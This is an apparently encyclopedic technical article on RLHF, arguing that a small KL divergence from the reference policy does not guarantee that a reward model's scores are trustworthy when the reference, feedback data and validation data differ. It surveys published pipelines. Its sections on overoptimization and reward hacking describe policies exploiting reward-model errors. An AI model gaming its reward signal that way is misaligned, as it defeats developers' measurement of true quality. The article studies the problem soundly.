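# Mismatch between the KL reference policy and the data a reward model was trained on

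## Background: reward models, policy training and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and an optimization algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses get a high score from the reward model. Most versions also subtract from this score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from a fixed starting point. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

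A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in y. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, and researchers use the same word for the language model being trained.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

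Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model pretrained on a large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with good responses that people wrote. The resulting model follows instructions and has roughly the right style. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good demonstrations are expensive. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is also often no single correct response to imitate. Most people find it easier to say which of two drafts is better than to write an ideal one.

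So the next stage collects comparisons. In the textbook version the fine-tuned model writes two responses to the same prompt and a labeller picks one. A reward model, typically a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, then learns to give the chosen response the higher score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

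P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Writing y_w for the response the labeller chose and y_l for the one the labeller rejected, the training loss is the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

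A pair contributes 0.31 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 point lower.

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response to that prompt does not change it. The data therefore determine how responses to a prompt compare with each other, but not the overall level of their scores. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another prompt scores 2, that is no evidence that the first response is better. Researchers set the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged 0.

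The labels are also noisy. When the researchers on that project compared pairs of summaries themselves, they agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to such data estimates an average preference and adds errors of its own.

### The training objective

The last stage trains the policy to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts from a training set and responses that the policy generates. The reference policy π_ref is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, and the policy starts as a copy of it, so the KL term starts at zero. The KL coefficient β is the increase in score needed to offset one unit of KL divergence.

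KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the policy has moved to 0.5 each. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, between the two probabilities. Swapping the distributions gives a different number, 0.37 nats, so KL is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one. The objective puts the policy first, so the penalty is heavy where the policy often produces something the reference rarely would. A policy that always answered B would be log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the reference, while one that always answered A would be only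 0.11 nats away.

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response to a prompt, which is infeasible. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the training code instead estimates it by sampling responses from the policy, computing the log-probability of each under the policy and the reference model, and averaging the difference.

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm, and with it the KL penalty, is a sum over tokens. The reward model scores the finished response once, at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes in describing its training set-up. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports one set of experiments with 24-token continuations and a KL target of 8 nats. That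 is a third of a nat per token, which means the policy's probability was about 1.4 times the reference's on a typical token and roughly 3,000 times the reference's over the whole continuation. At the same rate, a 500-token answer would reach 167 nats, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without the response length.

Training runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target KL and let β vary, raising it by up to 2% per update when KL was above the target and lowering it when KL was below. Many later projects fix β at a small value. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses 0.005.

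### What the objective's solution looks like

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel, and for each prompt

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

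The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. This argument is much older than language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a recent version of it.

The solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference" in a 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. If B scores 1 point more than A in the two-response example, the solution depends on β as follows.

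| β | Factor by which B gains on A | Probability of B | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

Two responses with equal scores keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy, however small β becomes. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, whatever its score. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes Z(x) but not the policy, so it doesn't matter here that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves this constant undetermined. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization* and use the same cancellation to train the policy directly on preference pairs. They write the score as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when they insert the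 score into the Bradley–Terry loss. This method needs no separate reward model, but it still uses β and the reference policy.

A real training run may not reach the optimum that the formula describes. Training takes a finite number of steps, and the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), separately limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version.

### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

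The reward model only estimates true quality, and training pushes the policy toward responses that it scores highly. Some of these responses are good, but others score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires true reward to strictly decrease as the reward-model score increases. In bad cases, the problem is obvious from the text itself. Lambert's textbook mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language and too many special characters.

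Measuring the effect with human labellers is expensive because every checkpoint of every run needs fresh labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward model, and treated its score as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score without paying for more labels.

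They optimized with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the model's weights. Best-of-n sampling's KL from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 4.5 for n = 256, and about 10 for n = 60,000.

Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then held in a new experiment that went to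 10 nats.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* still uses this method. It treats the gold score as true preference, measures KL from the supervised fine-tuned model, and defines the part of the proxy's score that the gold score does not match as "unbacked" reward. The method is limited because a gold reward model is itself a neural network trained on human labels. Such experiments can show how far a proxy departs from the gold model under optimization pressure, but they cannot reveal mistakes that both models share.

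### What the KL penalty is for

Researchers use the KL penalty for several purposes. It helps keep the text fluent and on topic. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged whether a continuation was positive in sentiment or vividly descriptive, and the team relied on the KL term for coherence, calling it part of the definition of the task. The penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the best policy for a fixed score puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. Stiennon and colleagues describe the KL term as an entropy bonus that encourages exploration and deters collapse onto a single kind of output. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) adds that the penalty preserves the reference policy's existing knowledge. Where developers keep collecting labels during training, slowing the policy's changes leaves time to update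 the reward model. Many papers also say that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate.

Researchers disagree about which of these jobs matters most. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the closed-form solution as the goal of training. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and training approximates the posterior. On this view, the penalty is justified because it defines the distribution that training is meant to reach, not because it stabilizes training. Variety is also valuable in itself, since a model that produced only the single best text would be a poor language model even if the reward function captured human preferences perfectly.

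Some alignment researchers who discussed the Bayesian argument were unconvinced. They replied that if one output really is best, the model should produce it, and if users want ten different samples, the reward should reflect that. They saw staying close to the original distribution as a stopgap, useful mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Others defended the penalty because they doubted that people will ever give good feedback on the hardest questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth. They wanted to stay near existing text as protection against bad feedback. A related defence is that a reward model need not work on arbitrary text if the policy only ever produces text much like the reference's. Both of these defences assume that the evaluator is fallible, whereas the Bayesian argument would hold even if the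 scores were perfect.

When Gao and colleagues varied β, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a larger penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues similarly that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty score by limiting how far the policy moves, but does not correct the score.

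Lambert's textbook describes a KL penalty to a reference policy as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026, but recipes for reasoning models and software agents often drop it. According to Lambert's lecture, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models train with no reference policy. Lambert's team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and set β to 0. Many of these systems take their reward from a program that checks the answer, which Lambert considers much less prone to overoptimization than a learned reward model.

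When a learned reward model supplies the score, the KL penalty's purposes require different things of the reference policy. The reference policy already has fluency, variety and general knowledge, so divergence from it is a sensible measure of whether the trained policy is losing them. The reward model's accuracy, however, depends on the examples it learned from.

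## Three distributions that are often treated as one

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label ℓ that marks one of them as better. The feedback distribution μ is the distribution these records come from. It splits into a prompt part, a response part and a labelling part:

μ(x, y₁, y₂, ℓ) = μ(x) · μ(y₁, y₂ | x) · μ(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂)

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) factors the records in the same way. The prompt part is the frequency of each kind of request. The response part depends on who or what wrote the candidate answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, lists several possible sources for the rejected response: the policy that wrote the chosen one, an earlier checkpoint, a generator built to write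 bad answers, or people. The labelling part is the probability that the labeller prefers y₁, which varies with the labeller's expertise and instructions. If one team hires doctors and another hires students to label the same pairs of medical answers, the two datasets have different labelling parts and therefore different μ.

The validation distribution ν has the same three parts, because a test set for a reward model is also a collection of labelled comparisons. Gao and colleagues held back a random tenth of the feedback, which makes ν equal to μ. A test set from elsewhere can differ from μ in any or all of its prompts, responses and labellers.

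The reference policy π_ref gives the probability of a response given a prompt, but contains no prompts or labels. The prompts for computing the KL divergence must therefore come from elsewhere, normally the set on which the policy trains, and a reported KL figure is an average over them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses separate notation for its fixed set of preference pairs and the prompts on which the policy generates text during training. So π_ref can match only the response part of μ. It does so exactly when both responses in every pair are independent samples from π_ref, which means μ(y₁, y₂ | x) = π_ref(y₁|x) · π_ref(y₂|x).

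### What each distribution determines

The feedback distribution determines what the evaluator could learn. Ackermann and colleagues point out that even with unlimited labels, fitting the Bradley–Terry loss produces the reward model that does best on average over μ, and that this model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly. Mistakes on responses that are rare under μ barely affect the average. Suppose one kind of response appears in 1 of every 10,000 pairs, and in all of those pairs the reward model scores the worse response 1 point higher than the better one when it should score it 1 point lower. The average loss rises by only 0.0001. The pairing of responses also matters. Zhao notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals and little about subtle factual errors.

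The validation distribution ν determines what we know about the reward model's accuracy, which is usually measured as the share of pairs from ν in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. The tested region consists of the kinds of prompts and responses on which someone has measured this accuracy and found it adequate. A reward model may work well outside the tested region, but there is no direct evidence that it does. A kind of response that appeared in the training data still has to be tested, because the reward model may have failed to learn from it.

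The KL penalty compares the policy only with π_ref and does not depend on μ or ν. Training a new reward model on completely different data would change the scores, but not the KL divergence between any given policy and π_ref.

### The common claim and its premise

Researchers often describe the KL penalty as if it measured distance from the training data of the reward model (RM). Ackermann and colleagues write that it "keeps the model close to the training distribution of the RM". Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it "discourages the policy from diverging too far from the RM's training distribution". Zhao says that it keeps the policy "near the region where the reward model was trained". Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They describe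 the penalty as an attempt to keep the policy close to π_ref, in the hope that this will stop it from overfitting to an inaccurate reward model.

The inference from a small KL to trustworthy scores has several links:

- The policy is close to π_ref.
- On the prompts used in policy training, π_ref is close to the responses in μ.
- The evaluator is accurate on μ.
- The evidence for that accuracy comes from a ν that is close to μ.

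The penalty helps only with the first link. The others depend on how a team collected its data and chose its reference, and no setting of β can make them true. The common claim therefore relies on the seldom-stated premise that μ, ν and π_ref are the same or nearly the same.

The premise is reasonable in the textbook procedure. The supervised fine-tuned model supplies the labelled responses and also serves as the reference, and the test pairs are a random sample of the feedback. The policy's responses therefore have the same distribution as the labelled ones when policy training begins, and the two distributions stay roughly the same as long as the KL is small.

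The premise is easy to overlook because a single model fills two roles. Ackermann and colleagues use one symbol for the model that both produced the labelled pairs and serves as the reference in the penalty. Ono and colleagues use two, π_SFT for the source of the labelled responses and π_ref for the reference, and their description of the penalty holds if the two models are the same or similar. They also observe that developers who use a third party's reward model often have no access to its training data. Such a developer can compute the KL divergence from the reference precisely but can't tell how far the reference is from the data the reward model was trained on.

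Zhao's chapter makes the common claim but also gives reasons to qualify it. It lists other sources of rejected responses and defines a "reward-model generalization gap", which compares the reward model's performance on π_train, the distribution that generated the comparisons, with its performance on the optimized policy's responses. In these terms, the penalty keeps the policy near the labelled data only if π_train and π_ref are close.

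### Theory in which the reference produced the data

Much of the theoretical work on KL-regularized training builds the premise into its set-up. Huang and colleagues assume that both responses in each labelled pair are independent samples from π_ref, and that the prompts in the feedback have the same distribution as the prompts on which the policy will be judged. To measure how well the data cover a policy they use the coverage coefficient, which is the policy's average density ratio:

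C(π) = average over the policy's responses of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

The denominator should be the probability of the response in the feedback data. It is π_ref here only because of the assumption about sampling. The assumption makes the KL divergence and the coverage coefficient two summaries of the same ratio, since KL averages its logarithm and the coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself. (Huang and colleagues argue that KL is too weak a constraint even so.)

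*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) likewise assumes that the reference generated both responses in each pair. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) treats π_ref as the behaviour policy, the standard term for the policy that generated the data. Both measure coverage by the largest value of π/π_ref, whereas Huang and colleagues use the average.

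The assumption is attractive because it gives theorists some coverage for free. If all scores lie between 0 and R, the constant Z(x) in the closed-form solution is at least 1, because it is the reference's average of exp(r/β). The optimal policy therefore never gives a response more than exp(R/β) times its probability under the reference. This limit can be very large when β is small, but it is finite, and it depends only on the score range and β. If some other source supplied the data, the relevant ratio is

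π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) = [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] · [π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x)]

where μ(y|x) is the probability of a single response in the feedback data. The KL coefficient limits the first factor on the right and has no effect on the second.

Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, analyses both situations. In the first, the data come from running π_ref. The exponential bound then applies to whole responses when text is generated token by token. When actions have partly random consequences, Liu proves a weaker form of coverage, in which events that are rare under the optimal policy can be much rarer still in the reference data. In the second, the data come from a fixed distribution μ with no assumed connection to π_ref. The penalty does not guarantee coverage here, so Liu assumes it. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the largest ratio of the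 optimal policy's visits to μ.

Work that centres on the reference policy can still assume coverage. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* defines a "local" coverage condition, which requires every policy within a given KL distance of the reference to satisfy a coverage bound with a fixed constant. A limit on KL does not guarantee this bound, so the condition is a further assumption about the reference.

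### When the reference and the data source differ

In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) explicitly drop the assumption that the reference policy generated the data. They study Q-learning, a family of algorithms that estimate the long-run value of each action in each state, here from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. For a language model, the state would be the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action would be the next token. A behaviour policy μ generated the trajectories, while the KL penalty uses π_ref. The penalty keeps the learned policy close to the data if the two policies are the same, but if they differ, Hao and colleagues write, KL regularization "no longer directly constrains the learned policy toward the behavior policy".

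Since the penalty cannot then provide coverage, they state it as a condition. Let d*(s, a) be the probability that the optimal policy π* reaches state s at a given step and takes action a there, and let d^μ(s, a) be the corresponding probability for the policy that generated the data. There must be a finite number C such that, at every step and for every s and a,

d*(s, a) ≤ C · d^μ(s, a)

The optimal policy in this condition maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, so it depends on the reference. Because it only reweights the reference's action probabilities, it sometimes takes every action the reference might take, even bad ones, though perhaps very rarely. The data must therefore include every action the reference could take, but only in the states that the optimal policy visits.

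Choosing a different reference therefore changes which data are sufficient. Suppose a reference model sometimes opens with a clarifying question, but none of the labelled responses do. The optimal policy will sometimes open with a question too, so no finite C exists and the guarantee fails. If the reference had produced the data, such questions would have had a positive probability of appearing, and C would automatically have been finite.

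Language models normally give every token a positive probability, so if one language model generated the data and another is the reference, the condition formally holds, but the size of C still matters. If the optimal policy opens with a question 20% of the time and the data source does so 0.1% of the time, C is at least 200. Hao and colleagues derive sample sizes proportional to C, so their guarantee would need at least 200 times as many samples as it would with perfectly matched data.

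Two algorithms have proven guarantees. The first uses the estimated values as they are, and its required sample size contains the factor exp(H(H + 1)/β), where H is the number of steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. With 10 steps and β = 1, this factor is about 6 × 10⁴⁷. The second, pessimistic algorithm lowers its estimate for an action by an amount that shrinks as the action appears more often in the data. This removes the exponential factor but leaves C in place. The correction depends on how often actions appear in the data, which is the information that a penalty toward a different reference lacks.

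The framework is still narrower than the general problem. The recorded trajectories and the policy's own trajectories start from the same distribution of initial states, so the prompts are in effect assumed to match. The algorithms also observe true rewards rather than a reward model's estimates from comparisons, so there is no labelling part. Only the response part of μ can differ. The analysis has no counterpart to ν either, because the bounds follow from the number of samples and the coverage condition, without a separate test.

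Hao and colleagues qualify their point about mismatched references by saying that a penalty toward a fixed reference can stabilize learning even when a different policy produced the data. As evidence, they cite *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to learn equilibrium strategies from recorded play in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The result depends on a demanding condition that the records cover whatever can happen when one player follows the equilibrium strategy and the other does anything. Under that condition, Chen and colleagues report an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n recorded games, compared with 1/√n in earlier work without the penalty, and they need no pessimistic correction.

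"Stabilize" here means that the penalty limits how far an error in the estimated values can move the policy. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the total difference between the learned and correct action probabilities is at most 2/β times the largest estimation error. A larger β therefore makes the policy less sensitive to errors, but the size of the errors depends on the data, so the coverage condition is still necessary. Chen and colleagues also describe the penalty as a barrier that keeps the learned policy within the "safe" support of the reference, since an action the reference almost never takes stays rare whatever its estimated value. The actions within that support are safe in the relevant sense only if the data cover them.

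The formal result is weaker support than the citation suggests. As printed, the theorem requires

4H²/β + 4H² · log(1/α) ≤ 1

where α is the smallest positive probability that the reference gives to any action. If the reference ever chooses between two or more actions at random, α is at most 1/2, the second term is at least 2.77 and the inequality fails. A reference that never randomizes can satisfy it, but the penalty then forces the learned policy to copy the reference. Hao and colleagues' own theorem for their non-pessimistic algorithm is better evidence. It applies at any positive β and allows the reference and the data source to differ, and the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories as long as C is finite. Its cost is the exponential factor.

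### Four ways the distributions can stand to one another

Comparing π_ref with μ and ν requires pairing it with the prompts used in policy training. In the table below, the distributions "match" if those prompts and the reference policy's responses to them resemble the prompts and responses in the labelled data. The examples are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | How it could arise | What is at risk |
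|---|---|---|
| μ, ν and π_ref all match | A team labels samples from its fine-tuned model, tests the reward model on held-out pairs and uses the same fine-tuned model as the reference | The policy starts in the tested region but may drift out of it |
| Only π_ref differs | The team replaces its fine-tuned model with a newer one and keeps the old reward model | The policy may be outside the tested region from the first step, when KL is zero |
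| Only ν differs | The team labels samples from the reference but tests the reward model on a public benchmark | The penalty holds the policy near the feedback data, but nobody has measured the evaluator's accuracy there |
| All three differ | The team downloads a reward model, relies on its benchmark score and uses its own fine-tuned model as the reference | Neither a small KL nor a high benchmark score is direct evidence about the policy's responses |

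When all three distributions match, KL is at least relevant, because it measures how far the policy has moved from the data the reward model was trained on. Even then, a small KL may not be enough to keep the reward model reliable.

When only the reference differs, raising β, the usual remedy for signs of overoptimization, can backfire because it pulls the policy back toward a model whose responses the reward model was not trained on. As β grows very large, the policy converges to the reference, and the reward model is then only as reliable as it is on the reference's own output. Held-out accuracy does not show whether that reliability is high or low.

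When only the validation data differ, the reward model may be adequate, but the team lacks the evidence to know. If the benchmark's comparisons are easier than those between two samples from the reference policy, the team will trust the reward model too much. If they are harder, the team may reject a reward model that would have worked well. Labelling a fresh sample of the reference policy's responses would settle the question without changing the training run.

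When all three differ, the same fresh labels would still help, because ν would then match the reference and only μ would differ. The reward model would have been trained on other data but tested on the kind of responses the policy produces when training begins. This is a better basis for judging whether to trust the scores early in training than a test on other responses, even if the reward model was trained on responses from the reference.

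In practice, mismatches vary in degree and can affect only one part of a distribution. A team might label its reference model's answers to short questions and then train the policy on requests to summarize long documents. The reward model would then have been trained on the reference model's responses, but never on a summary. KL doesn't measure this mismatch, because it compares two distributions over responses to the same prompt. It doesn't measure problems with the labels either. If the labellers consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, and the same people labelled the test set, the reward model could score well on ν and still pass their mistake on to a policy that stays close to the reference.

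## Where feedback, validation and reference come from in actual pipelines

Published pipelines rarely follow the textbook procedure, in which one supervised model generates every labelled response and then serves as the KL reference. Developers usually collect feedback on responses from several models, then keep the policy close to only one model.

Four projects established the method. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early assistant. *Llama 2* (2023) documents Meta's family of openly released chat models. As later examples of open practice,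 the Allen Institute for AI published a complete training recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024), and Liu, Zeng and colleagues released reward models built from public preference data in *Skywork-Reward* (2024).

| Pipeline | Who wrote the labelled responses | Prompts | How the evaluator was tested | KL reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit users, several supervised models, best-of-n sampling, earlier RL policies | Reddit posts | Held-out comparisons, news summaries, edited summaries | The supervised model of the policy's own size |
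| Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly supervised models, some RL policies | Labelling: customers' and labellers' prompts. Policy training: customers' only | Prompts from other customers; in one experiment, other labellers | A separate supervised model for each policy size |
| Bai and colleagues | One 52-billion-parameter model, best-of-n samples from it, later RL policies | Labelling: crowdworkers' conversations. Policy training: these plus model-written prompts | Held-out comparisons and a test set written by researchers | The policy's starting point |
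| *Llama 2* | Two variants of the chat model per pair, plus public datasets | Annotators' own prompts, plus those in the public datasets | 1,000 held-out comparisons per batch, plus public test sets | An "original policy", checkpoint not specified |
| *Tulu 3* | A pool of outside models; the team's supervised model wrote one side of some pairs | Reused and new prompts from many sources | Benchmark scores of models trained on each judge's labels | The supervised model |
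| Liu and colleagues | 19 language models and some people | Seven public datasets | A public benchmark | None; the user chooses one |

### Several sources of feedback, one reference

Stiennon and colleagues published the source of each group of comparisons, so readers can count how often the reference policy's summaries were included. The final reward models were trained on about 64,700 comparisons. The reference for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy wrote one of the summaries in 650 of them (1%) and never wrote both. The reference for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy appears in 2,781 (4%). More than half of the comparisons involved only Reddit users' own summaries and samples from two early supervised models. The researchers write that they had no systematic plan and sampled from whichever policies seemed best at the time.

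They also write that the KL term "ensures the policy doesn't learn to produce outputs that are too different" from those the reward model saw in training. Because so few of the labelled samples came from the reference, whether the KL term does this depends on how closely the reference's summaries resemble those of the other models. They are probably very similar, because all the supervised models learned from the same collection of Reddit summaries, but KL from the reference does not measure that similarity.

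Some of the feedback was on summaries from policies far from the reference. In more than 4,000 comparisons, both summaries came from a policy that reinforcement learning had moved 19 nats from the 1.3-billion-parameter reference. The final policy of that size ended 18 nats away, so if the two moved in similar directions, it was closer to the labelled data than its KL suggests. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended only 14 nats from its reference, but it had less feedback on text like its own than the smaller policy did, because the labelled data contained no samples from any RL policy of its size.

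InstructGPT's KL reference was a supervised model that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned for 2 passes through the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in because this helped the PPO stage. They give these details in an appendix. Their formula for the KL penalty names the supervised fine-tuned model, but elsewhere in the paper they use that name for a different model, trained for 16 passes. They report that most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and some from policies trained with PPO, but they do not say which supervised policies.

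"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" used one reward model for policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The feedback data and the β of 0.02 were the same for all three, but each size had its own reference, and these references may lie at different distances from the labelled responses. Labellers wrote some of the 33,000 reward model prompts, whereas all 31,000 PPO prompts came from customers.

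In a side experiment, Ouyang and colleagues chose a reference for reasons unrelated to the reward model. RLHF had lowered performance on some standard language benchmarks, and they tested whether a stronger KL penalty would restore it. They used pretrained GPT-3 as the reference and raised β as high as 2, 100 times their usual value. Performance did not fully recover, and the reward dropped significantly. They do not list pretrained GPT-3 as a source of comparisons, so a large β pulled the policy toward a model whose responses may not have been in the reward model's training data.

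### Feedback that follows the policy

Anthropic's assistant comes closest to the textbook case, but only at its largest size. Bai and colleagues started with a 52-billion-parameter "context-distilled" model, trained to respond as if a prompt of exemplary dialogues preceded each conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with it and chose between two responses at each turn, which produced 86,000 comparisons. For another 54,000, the team usually drew best-of-16 samples from the same model, scored by an early preference model (the paper's term for a reward model). Best-of-16 sampling keeps the distribution within 1.8 nats of the original model. The last 22,000 comparisons came from a series of RLHF policies that the team updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

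The RLHF policies started from context-distilled models, and the KL penalty measured divergence from those models. For the 52-billion-parameter policy, the reference model had therefore generated both responses in about half of the comparisons, and the responses in most of the rest came from a distribution close to its own.

Bai and colleagues also trained policies at six smaller sizes, down to 13 million parameters. The reference models for these runs were small too, and the data contained almost no text from them. Bai and colleagues warn that samples from small models tend to fall outside the preference model's training distribution, which they think probably caused some of the instability in those runs. This mismatch existed from the first step, when KL was zero. Crowdworkers' ratings still improved for models more than fifty times smaller than the one that wrote most of the data, so training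 can be useful even when the feedback data contains almost no text from the reference model.

The labelling instructions also left gaps in the data. In conversations meant to test safety, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of two responses at each turn, and the conversation continued from that response. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies late in hostile conversations. Bai and colleagues connect this to an early problem in which policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The prompts used to train the policy also differed from the labelled ones. The team took 137,000 from the crowdworkers' conversations and had a language model write another 369,000 in imitation of them.

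*Llama 2* explains that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the chat model's outputs change, so Meta's team gathered new preferences from the latest models before each round of training. Annotators wrote a prompt and compared responses from two model variants, and new batches of labels arrived weekly. The team held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, so the validation distribution changed along with the feedback.

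It is unclear whether the reference changed too, because the KL formula in *Llama 2* refers to an "original policy" without identifying the checkpoint. In the early rounds, the team fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring of several samples, and only later ran PPO, starting from the resulting checkpoint. If that checkpoint was the reference, the reference was close to the recent feedback. If the reference was the first supervised model, it was several rounds behind the labels, and a policy could have a large KL from it while producing text much like the newest labelled responses.

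Meta's collection also included about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, such as answers from Stack Exchange and summaries from OpenAI's project. The team wanted its reward model to judge Llama 2-Chat's outputs specifically, but it saw no harm from the public data. It kept the data, hoping to help the reward model generalize and make it harder to exploit.

### Preference data from other organizations' models

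For each prompt, the Tulu team sampled responses from four models in a pool of open and proprietary ones. GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team took the response with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The team then trained its supervised model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), using that same model as the reference.

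That model wrote one of the two responses in each of 19,444 pairs, the only set that *Tulu 3* labels as on-policy, meaning that it includes samples from the model being trained. The set makes up 7% of the 271,409 pairs in the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model. In a comparison on the same prompts, including on-policy responses gave better average benchmark results than using only other models' responses. Results improved again when the team took prompts from existing public datasets and generated new responses and labels for them. Because the team changed the responses and labels together, their effects cannot be separated in this second experiment.

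To choose a judge, the team compared five language models by training a separate model on each one's labels. The trained models' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. This comparison tests the whole pipeline and does not measure how often a judge agrees with people on the reference model's responses.

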